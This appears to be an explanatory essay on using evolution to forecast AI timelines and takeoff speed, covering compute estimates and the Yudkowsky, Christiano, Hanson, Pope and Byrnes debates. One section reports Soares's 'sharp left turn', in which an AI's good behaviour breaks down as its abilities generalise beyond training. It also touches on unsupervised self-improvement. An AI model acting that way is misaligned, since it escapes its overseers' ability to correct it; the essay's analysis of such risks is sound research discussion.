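The best-known estimate of this kind comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report, which she discusses in an interview in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), tries to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable. Cotra thought they had underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program to run on it, and she used six comparisons with biology to estimate that amount. One was the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

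Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, number about 10²¹ at any time, and she assumed that each performs about 10,000 FLOPS. The total is

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She used nematodes because their combined 10²⁵ FLOPS slightly exceeds the total for all seven billion people, and the human population was far smaller for most of the past. Her result is close to the corrected minimum of 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP from Shulman and Bostrom's figures, though the two estimates count different animals.

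Both need a way to convert the activity of neurons into arithmetic. Cotra estimated a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOPS because it has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each firing about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) objects that all her estimates depend on this one narrow figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also uses 10¹⁵, but explains that the conversion is difficult because brains don't do arithmetic on numbers, and the exact timing of signals and the surrounding chemistry can affect what a neuron does. AI Impacts collected published estimates for the human brain that range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS.

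The conversion also raises the final stretch's share, because human neurons have many more connections than a worm's and so take more computation to simulate. With 10⁷ people at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each for 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, the final stretch comes to 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. That is one part in 50,000 of Cotra's total, about 30,000 times the share found by counting neurons.

### Paying for the world as well as the brains

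Sempere objects that neurons need something to respond to. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board, and simulated animals would need a simulated world, though he couldn't say how detailed it would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the necessary hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the video game *Minecraft* and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for one simulation of Earth's atmosphere, both negligible beside 10⁴¹.

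But those figures cover only a single copy of a fairly coarse simulated world. In the discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a reader calculated that giving every worm its own graphics card would multiply the computation required by about ten million. The reader doubted that worms needed such realistic surroundings and preferred to assume one card for each of ten billion human-sized animals, in which case simulating the world would take about as much computation as simulating the brains.

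Ahuja and Schmidt also collected estimates that start from physics. The blogger Meandering Moose assumed that a faithful simulation must include every atom in living things and their surroundings, and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil started from the energy that Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, and the theoretical minimum energy to erase one bit of information. After large deductions for inefficiency and for sunlight that played no part in evolution, he got 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. He also suggested raising Cotra's figure by up to six orders of magnitude to account for the possibility that Earth was lucky.

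Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Erdil's theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a real human brain or body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPS on about 20 watts, and at that efficiency a billion years of sunlight would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Their totals presumably count only a minute part of the sunlight, and they depend heavily on how large that part was, so their agreement with Cotra is less impressive than it looks.

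Cotra gave the evolution estimate only 10% of the weight in her forecast, which put the median date for transformative AI in the 2050s. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised the probability of transformative AI by 2050 to 60% and put the probability by 2036 at 35%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the late dates mainly to her assumption that better algorithms would improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. It also misreports her evolution estimate as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times her actual figure of 10⁴¹.

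### Compared with training an AI model

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among the largest published estimates for any model. Spread over a year, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

| Computation | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
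| Final stretch, at 1 FLOPS per neuron | 2 × 10³² | 400,000 |
| Final stretch, with Cotra's figure for the brain | 2 × 10³⁶ | 4 billion |
| All animal brains, Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion |
| All animal brains, highest figure from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 8 trillion trillion |

Repeating the final stretch of evolution, starting from an ape, would take much less computation than repeating the rest. It would still take hundreds of thousands of times as much as training Grok 4, even if the neurons were simulated in the way that needs the least computation.

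Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years to get from the computation used to train Grok 4 to Cotra's total. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because part of the growth came from companies spending more each year, and they can't multiply their budgets indefinitely.

### Why the total is only a loose upper bound

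Ahuja and Schmidt call evolution's computation a "soft upper bound" on what engineers should need. Engineers who could repeat everything evolution did should get a similar result, unless the result on Earth depended on unusual luck, but they would have little reason to repeat all of it.

Natural selection favored intelligence only when it helped animals reproduce. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to be useful. Selection also acted on many other traits, including immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, and the failure of one mutation did not make similar ones less likely to occur. Lineages got stuck with designs that no small change could improve. An engineer could have made a larger change or set a series of gradually harder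 tests.

Evolution's way of testing creatures was wasteful. Using Cotra's figure for the brain, 30 years of one person's thinking takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, several times what it took to train GPT-3. Selection gets very little information from that computation, mainly how many children the person left. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an engineer could measure an artificial creature's ability with far less computation than its whole life would take.

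They thought such improvements might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and could find no good basis for choosing between these numbers. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The last is only ten seconds of a human brain's activity, so the range is too wide to be much use in a forecast.

A wasteful search can still produce excellent designs. Cotra told Filan that eyes are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make, and have many more megapixels. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but take far more resources to make. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need to be about ten times as large as her estimate for the brain. Engineers might therefore save a great deal of computation on the search, but lose some of that saving by running a less efficient design.

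They can also copy what evolution found. The basic idea of artificial neural networks came from the brain, and a model that learns from books uses the results of human thinking. This helps explain how language models could learn to write fluently with far less computation than even the final stretch of evolution involved.

It is less clear how much of what evolution found is stored in the genome. In the discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader compared a newborn's brain to a network that evolution had already trained. Another replied that the genome is far too small to describe the brain's connections, so nearly all of the detail must come from experience. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into 750 megabytes. But a short description can be hard to find, so the genome's size doesn't show how much searching evolution did.

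Engineers may also be able to reduce the computation much more for some steps than for others. Suppose they could reproduce everything before the human–chimpanzee split with a ten-billionth of Cotra's total, but still needed a thousandth of the computation evolution used for the steps after it. The steps before the split would then take 10³¹ FLOP and the steps after it 2 × 10³³. The later steps would make up more than 99% of the engineers' computation, although they were one part in 50,000 of evolution's.

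## Would engineers meet the same sudden rise?

The steps from ape to human could have been easy for evolution and still be hard for engineers. Writers on AI have argued about this for years, mostly in blog posts and technical reports, and nobody has found an experiment that would settle it. Most of the dispute is about transfer, the premise that what was easy for evolution is easy for engineers. But the answer also depends on whether engineers take the steps in the same order as evolution did.

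### Eighty years, then ninety

Yudkowsky imagined that engineers take 80 years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. He wrote that he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to reach *Homo sapiens*.

He reasoned that engineering should be no harder than evolution at any stage, because evolution can't reach a design whose intermediate forms are useless. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but rare in nature because half a wheel doesn't help an animal survive. Cells do contain one in ATP synthase, the molecule that makes their chemical fuel. An engineer can picture the whole wheel and then build it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, and less than two million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Engineers who had managed the first stage should therefore be able to complete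 the second quickly.

Yudkowsky himself pointed out a gap in this argument. Engineering could be easier than evolution at every stage and still follow a different pattern. Evolution took about 598 million years over the first part and 1.6 million over the second. Suppose engineers took 80 years over the first part and 90 over the second. They would be about 7.5 million times faster than evolution on the first and 18,000 times faster on the second, but the second part would still take them longer than the first.

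He thought this unlikely, because nobody has evidence for that irregularity. He also pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share nearly all their brain structures, and compared human intelligence to icing on a chimpanzee cake. He wrote that it would be strange if engineers could make that much cake and then fail to make a little icing.

The argument from anatomy is the stronger of the two, and the finding that a human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain supports it. The argument from irregularity is weaker because engineers' advantage over evolution varies enormously between abilities. Computers could do arithmetic far better than people decades before robots could walk reliably. In Yudkowsky's example, the two advantages differ by a factor of about 420, which isn't obviously large by comparison.

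In a footnote, he wrote that if the two periods did turn out to be about equal, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* on most tasks without building anything like it, much as chess programs beat people without playing as people do. His comparison therefore assumes that engineers first build something like a hominin brain. If they did and then spent decades just short of human ability, that would be strong evidence against him, but the same delay with a machine of a very different design would be much weaker evidence.

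### Selection for something else

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that humans rose abruptly and that simple changes to an ape might have been enough to cause this, but he denied that we should expect AI to rise in the same way. In his view, chimpanzees are bad at technology and science because selection never favoured those abilities in them. An ability can stay undeveloped for millions of years while it brings no advantage, then improve very quickly once it becomes useful.

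He gave two reasons why evolution did not favor the abilities that later let humans dominate the planet. Selection can't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to the group. An ape that teaches others a better way to crack nuts may gain almost nothing itself.

Unlike evolution, AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. If general reasoning makes a system more useful, they will accept higher costs or slower answers to get a crude form of it early. They won't wait to add reasoning until they have built a system with all the other abilities of an ape. So although Christiano accepts that the last steps were easy for evolution, he rejects the claims that they will be as easy for engineers and that engineers will take the steps in the same order.

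The takeoff he expects is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. He predicts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double.

Christiano also argued that the human example can change our expectations only so much. Suppose we are choosing between two hypotheses:

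- D: intelligence tends to rise in jumps, whatever the process that produces it.
- C: intelligence rises smoothly when something selects for it throughout.

We observe a jump, J, in human evolution. Under C, a jump would still occur if selection had neglected the relevant abilities and then turned to them. Call the probability of that π. Since no probability can exceed 1, the evidence favours D by at most

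P(J | D) / P(J | C) ≤ 1/π.

If π is 50%, the human example can at most double the odds of D. Someone who began with a 20% belief in D, or odds of 1 to 4, would then end at no more than 1 to 2, or 33%. If π is only 5%, the odds could rise twentyfold, to 5 to 1, or 83%. How much the human example supports D therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's story was before anyone looked at the result.

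The slow growth of hominin brains gives some support to the idea that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or reasoning, because it suggests that extra brain tissue was often not worth the energy. But this is evidence about the value of a larger brain in general, not about culture or reasoning in particular.

Christiano's account would be hard to defend if an ability that developers had measured and funded for many years suddenly improved sharply without a comparable jump in spending. He expects sudden improvements in abilities that nobody had been trying to improve, so those would not be evidence against his account.

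### Could apes have had culture sooner?

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, divided Christiano's argument into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, which he gave a 50% probability. The second is that engineers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems, which he gave 30%. If the argument needs both claims to be true and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of being right by his estimates.

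Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful to animals with lower general and social intelligence | 40% | A sudden rise once the other abilities are good enough |
| Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it | 45% | A smoother rise, as Christiano expects |
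| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve before the other abilities | 15% | A sudden rise once the other abilities exist |

The first explanation has some mathematics behind it. If learners copy a technique correctly with probability p, the chain of copies lasts on average

1/(1 − p)

generations before someone gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy that is ten generations, at 95% it is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Small, steady improvements in copying therefore have a larger and larger effect on how long knowledge lasts. A species might gain little from culture for a long time and then gain a great deal. But some techniques are much easier to copy than others, so a species that slowly got better at copying might acquire them a few at a time.

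Christiano's argument depends on the second explanation. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust what they hear. Ngo replied that other kinds of cooperation overcame similar obstacles, probably by starting among relatives, and he found it hard to see why early culture would not have done the same. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of artificial selection.

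On the second question, Ngo pointed to the history of AI. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limitations, in 1969. AI researchers also understand their systems less well than most engineers understand theirs, since an automatic training process sets the details. They could miss an important idea for years while computers keep getting faster. If the idea works better on faster computers, finding it late would cause a larger jump than finding it earlier.

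Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. They might want sound judgement but have only exam questions to test with, and hope that training a model to answer them also improves its judgement. Training would then resemble evolution in selecting for one thing and producing another as a side effect.

This last point is the most damaging to Christiano's argument, because it concerns what developers select for. His argument doesn't depend on their being clever, since even clumsy researchers would make fairly steady progress in usefulness if they kept whatever was more useful, although a long-overlooked idea could still cause a jump. Ngo also noted a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in animals. People can do the parts of a job that a machine does badly, so a system with uneven abilities can still be valuable, while an animal has to do everything well enough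 to survive.

Ngo described his numbers as very rough, and the argument moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The numbers are best read as a sign of how unsettled the biology is. If artificial selection for social learning produced cumulative culture in some other animal within a few hundred generations, that would be good evidence for Christiano's side. The experiment would take thousands of years with apes.

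### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in 2021, and the two then discussed it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky's main objection was that the human example is still evidence about which designs for a mind are possible, even though evolution had a different aim from engineers. He argued that selection changes only a modest number of genes in a few million years. If that was enough to turn an ape into something that could eventually build a nuclear reactor, there must be designs in which a small addition provides a huge range of abilities at once. Selection favoured human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later proved capable of nuclear physics.

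He also rejected the idea that a machine with nearly all the right components should have a large part of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Apes can't drive cars, even at ten times the human accident rate. Similarly, no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

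Christiano's Bayesian limit didn't persuade him. He wrote that stories that explain away an inconvenient example often have a low prior probability, which makes π small. He thought Christiano had treated smooth progress as the default and then looked for reasons to set the exceptions aside.

But Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look somewhat different when developers are trying to build general ability, and he found it plausible that AI would first become general with a much simpler "brain" than a chimpanzee's. He argued that this would not slow progress much, since developers could quickly give such a system a hundred times more computing power. The system might also have abilities that early humans lacked, such as fast, exact arithmetic and access to its own code.

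Yudkowsky has good reason to say that small changes can have large effects, because humans are an example. The comparison of impacts is less convincing, because *Homo sapiens*, like chimpanzees, had little impact on the planet for most of its history. The gap between chimpanzees and an industrial civilisation includes everything people have learned since the last changes to the brain, so it greatly overstates what those changes did by themselves.

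Their disagreement can at least be tested. Yudkowsky predicted that no four-year doubling of world output will come before the first one-year doubling. A few years of growth at 19%, the rate that doubles output in four years, would count heavily against him. But evidence in his favor would come only once the takeoff was already under way.

### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky, put forward a more alarming version of the evolutionary argument, which he called the "sharp left turn". He expected some AI system to begin applying its abilities far outside the situations it was trained on, and to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without much specific training. People, similarly, reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He also expected the system's good behaviour to break down at the same time. Evolution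 selected people for leaving descendants, but they invented contraception once they understood enough to do so.

Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. The essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

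Quintin Pope starts by pointing out that nearly everything most animals learn disappears when they die. Their offspring inherit genes, which change only slightly from one generation to the next. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it goes through about 1.2 billion steps of learning for every step that evolution takes. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Even if they pass on only one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge should build up about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes.

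On this account, humans rose suddenly because billions of steps of learning had been going to waste in each generation, and our ancestors found a way to keep a few of them. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting them all and keeping only a slight improvement to the design. Each new model uses several times more computation than the last, so even if developers could reuse all the computation that went into earlier models, the gain would be far less than a billionfold.

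Pope therefore rejects the inference from a sudden rise in human abilities to a similar rise in AI. He allows that a fast takeoff could still happen, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect useful new data much faster than people can. But he thinks forecasters should study those feedback loops directly rather than reason from human evolution. An AI system that suddenly became capable in many new fields, without new training data or either feedback loop, would be evidence against his view.

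His figure of 100,000 doesn't fit the archaeology well. If culture had immediately begun to advance 100,000 times as fast as evolution, hominins' lives should have changed dramatically within a few thousand years. Instead, their stone tools became more complex gradually over hundreds of thousands of years. Tools record only a small part of what people knew, but for most of that time hominins must have lacked something other than a way to pass on knowledge.

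### Is passing on knowledge enough?

Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, made a related objection in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals had ways to pass on information without genes long before humans existed. Parents teach their young, beavers leave dams behind, and conditions in the womb affect later development. About 10% of neurons in certain parts of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it, which could give young monkeys many things to imitate. Kulveit asked why animals that could already pass on information in these ways didn't evolve to pass on more, if the benefits were so enormous.

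He suggested that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search process in which ideas spread, compete and improve. Some particular discovery might have started it. In his imaginary example, an ape-like ancestor who can repeat one specific 128-bit message gains a magic spell and a 50% reproductive advantage. The spell would cause a sudden change even though the ancestor's brain could already handle 128 bits, so a wider channel would have made no difference.

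A defender of Pope could answer that the older channels were already full. If each generation can pass on only a fixed amount, it must lose old knowledge to make room for new, and it gains only a constant advantage over genes alone. Human culture could keep growing because people can add to what they inherit. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the limit disappeared, which was Kulveit's question. He argued only that we understand the human jump too poorly to rule out a similar one for AI.

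The best reply to Pope comes from the physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He divides the growth of knowledge into three parts:

1. People produce ideas and pass them on.
2. They judge which ideas are good.
3. They build further ideas on the ones they keep.

Pope explains the first part in detail but says much less about the other two. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. They can tell whether an idea makes sense, then use it or discard it. According to Byrnes, the AI systems available in January 2025 could do this to some extent within a single session, but couldn't make lasting changes to what they knew. A system that gained this ability could go far beyond existing knowledge, a transition he calls the sharp left turn.

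Byrnes still doesn't think evolution is a good analogy. He prefers a story that *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises, about an intelligent designer called Ev who sets up the first humans and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. The danger comes from how long a learner goes without supervision, so developers who checked their system constantly wouldn't be in Ev's position.

In the discussion of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), readers debated with Byrnes whether AI already has something like culture. One reader proposed that a million copies of a model could each work for a week, and developers could use the results to train its successor. Each generation would start ahead of the last, as human generations do. Byrnes expected this to fail in the long run because the model would learn from its own mistakes as if they were true, then make worse ones.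 Another reader answered that experiments and human reviewers could catch the mistakes before training.

If each generation of models learned mainly from its predecessors' work and kept improving in subjects where no program can check the answers, Byrnes would be wrong about what the models lack. If that improvement were gradual, it would also support Pope's view that passing on knowledge need not cause a leap in AI.

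### Many innovations, widely shared

Robin Hanson doubts that any single change explains much of the human rise. He and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog essays in 2008, later published as a book. Hanson thinks growth comes from a great many innovations, which people copy, trade and combine, and that a better mind is only one of the contributions.

In 2013 Yudkowsky summarised what this implies for AI, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest the results of their work. One machine with human-level ability would add little to an economy of seven billion people. As machines became cheaper, they would do more of the work and growth would gradually speed up, until the economy doubled every year or even every month. That would be a drastic change,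 but no single system would get far ahead of the others.

Hanson mainly disputes the premise that human power came easily. People became powerful through thousands of years of shared invention, so the short time it took to evolve a human brain is a poor guide to how easily that power arose. The Greenland Inuit's loss of the kayak and Einstein's debt to earlier mathematicians both support this point. Hanson also rejects the idea that the evolutionary pattern would carry over to AI, because an AI project would depend on ideas and products from the rest of the economy.

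Yudkowsky replied that people have never been able to use their gains to improve their own brains. Writing and science gave them better tools, but their neurons stayed just as slow. An AI system could use its gains to improve its own hardware and software, which would produce further gains.

He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads to k further neutrons on average. After 10,000 rounds, a k of 0.999 leaves fewer than one neutron for every 20,000 at the start, while a k of 1.001 multiplies them about 22,000 times. If AI improvement works like this, a small change in ability could separate a system that hardly improves itself from one that improves explosively.

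The mathematics is right, but it doesn't give the value of k for AI or the length of a round. Each round might include months of building chips or running experiments, and the next improvement might be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky himself presented the size of these returns as an open problem.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks less likely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. That weakens his detailed forecast but not his point about shared innovation. He would be wrong about shared innovation if one company's systems pulled far ahead and rivals couldn't catch up by copying its methods, hiring its staff or buying its products.

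### An algorithm still to be found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that AI will rise suddenly to superintelligence, by which he means the ability to work things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks language models will never reach that level, and he expects a different kind of AI to do so, built on a learning algorithm like the brain's.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It has roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm. The instructions for this design must be fairly simple, because they fit into a small genome and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet with this one design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't discovered yet.

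Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before the new systems can do anything impressive. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, and it would seem irrelevant until it could compete with language models. But a system that could reach human understanding could probably go beyond it with a little more work. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but beating everyone took little extra effort.

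He expects going from the first clearly relevant system to superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. By comparison, he says the same gap takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models. He also guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks the sudden rise would not require the system to improve itself.

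An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes admits that overlooked breakthroughs like this are rare, but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Another objection is that the first version would probably be inefficient, so someone with a huge data centre could get useful results from it long before anyone could run it on a gaming card. The rise would then be more gradual.

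Christiano's argument suggests a similar objection. Developers could use extra speed, size and copying to make up for a system's other weaknesses, so they would gain from those advantages before reaching human-level ability rather than all at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that something must then hold progress back for years between the first impressive system and superintelligence, and he can't see what it would be. This reply is weak because technical projects often run into unforeseen obstacles.

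Byrnes defends ease and transfer by making them more specific. He argues that if engineers find evolution's algorithm, they should get evolution's result. His argument doesn't require the whole history of AI to follow evolution's order, since language models can do a great deal first without getting any closer to the core. The cortex shows that some physical system can learn this way, but neither it nor the small size of the genome shows that the algorithm will run on one graphics card or that the last stage will take two years.

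By early 2026 he had changed his position slightly. He told an interviewer that he should never have predicted a "plateau" for language models, because they could keep improving in some respects while remaining worse than people in others. He supposed their recent progress would have surprised him if he had made a firm forecast. He still expected them to struggle more the further a task was from their training data.

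That expectation is the easiest part of Byrnes's case to check. If language models learned to develop new fields of knowledge over long periods without human help, the main reason to wait for another kind of AI would disappear. The rest of his case would be refuted if a brain-like system became useful and then took decades of work to reach human ability. If no brain-like system appears for some years, we learn much less, because in 2025 he thought one was probably five to 25 years away.

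## Has artificial intelligence moved quickly through the human range?

If the last steps to high intelligence are easy, a machine that matches a beginner at some task should soon overtake the best person alive. Machines have now gone from beginner level to the level of the best human in enough tasks for us to see how long it took.

### From beginner to champion

Chess has the best records. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points in their games. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The highest rating any person has reached is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first program at beginner level to 1957 and the first rated above every human, Rybka, to 2006, 49 years later.

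| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | What counts as the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Highest human rating |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Drawing with the world champion |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 | Beating the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft (a video game) | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Beating a strong professional |
| Labelling photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Error rate of one trained person |

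Some of these dates are uncertain. The first date in the chess series comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, and the last would be nine years earlier if we counted Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the last date is based on six draws against Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. The program never beat him. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, points out that the winning program looks less impressive if it isn't allowed to issue commands faster than a person can. But correcting these problems would not change the crossing times from decades to months.

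Chess programs also improved at about the same rate around the human level. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best program was rated 3558. The later ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

However, the range from beginner to champion partly reflects large differences in practice. A keen player can cover most of the distance between chess ratings of 800 and 2200 by studying. The claim about Einstein concerns people with similar training, whose abilities can span a much narrower range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts more than 30 years for the whole range, but programs took only 19 months to go from beating the European champion, in October 2015, to beating the world's top-ranked player.

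AI improved slowly at one medical task. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, software for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

The three-year figure for labelling photographs is less informative than it seems. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner level from five people, whose median score was 81%, and its top level from one person, who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1%. Nobody does this task for a living, so we don't know how good a person could become at it.

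All five rows describe programs built for a single task. Their slow progress is good evidence that the human range isn't narrow for every kind of machine. But Yudkowsky and Good were thinking of general intelligence, which language models match more closely. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics on the SAT, an American university entrance test. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. By late 2026, models were solving research problems. So language models went from the level of a good school-leaver to that of a professional in about three and a half years, which is far from overnight but more than ten times as fast as chess programs did.

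### How a test falls in a year

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems. Epoch AI then corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 has had 43 problems since June 2026. Faulty problems can lower a score, but they can't explain much of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would have been only about 9% on the remaining problems.

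Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many such tests into one scale, shows a less dramatic rise. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for Astra. The increase works out to about 15 points a year, in line with Epoch's figures of 14 to 15 for the trend since 2024.

Both results can be right, because a steady rise in ability produces a sudden rise in the score on any one test. In a common statistical model of tests, the expected score is

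1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and k describes how alike its problems are in difficulty. If a rise of 16 points took the Tier 4 score from 5% to 97.6%, k is about 0.42. With ability rising by a steady 15 points a year, the scores would then have been:

| Date | Expected score |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 0.01% |
| January 2025 | 0.2% |
| July 2025 | 5% |
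| October 2025 | 20% |
| January 2026 | 54% |
| April 2026 | 85% |
| July 2026 | 96% |

This is an illustration, and real scores rise unevenly with each new model. But someone watching only this test would have seen no progress for years, then rapid progress, then none again, even though ability rose at a constant rate. A test with a wider mixture of easy and hard problems has a smaller k and takes longer to cross.

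Tier 4 also covers only a small part of the human range. Nearly every adult would score zero on it, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% was entirely on tasks for specialists.

The index also averages over subjects, so a large gain in one raises it only a little. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The scale has no mark for an ordinary adult or for the best person alive, so we can't use it to measure how long AI takes to get from one to the other.

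The units of Epoch's scale are a deeper problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of extra capability, as each extra degree means the same amount of extra warmth. Stretching the upper half of Epoch's scale would keep the models in the same order but turn the straight line into a curve that bends upwards. We can therefore say only that there was no jump in these units, and the real change in what models can do could have been smoother or more abrupt.

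The trend may also be starting to steepen. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. At 15 points a year from GPT-5, the best model would have scored about 169 by then, so Fable 5.2 reached 174 roughly four months early. Epoch has changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so differences of a point or two between editions mean little. The five-point gap is larger than that, but it comes from only one model.

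One change of pace is clearer. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. In a separate analysis of several measures, Epoch found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy to train models on them by trial and error. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

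### Longer tasks and messier ones

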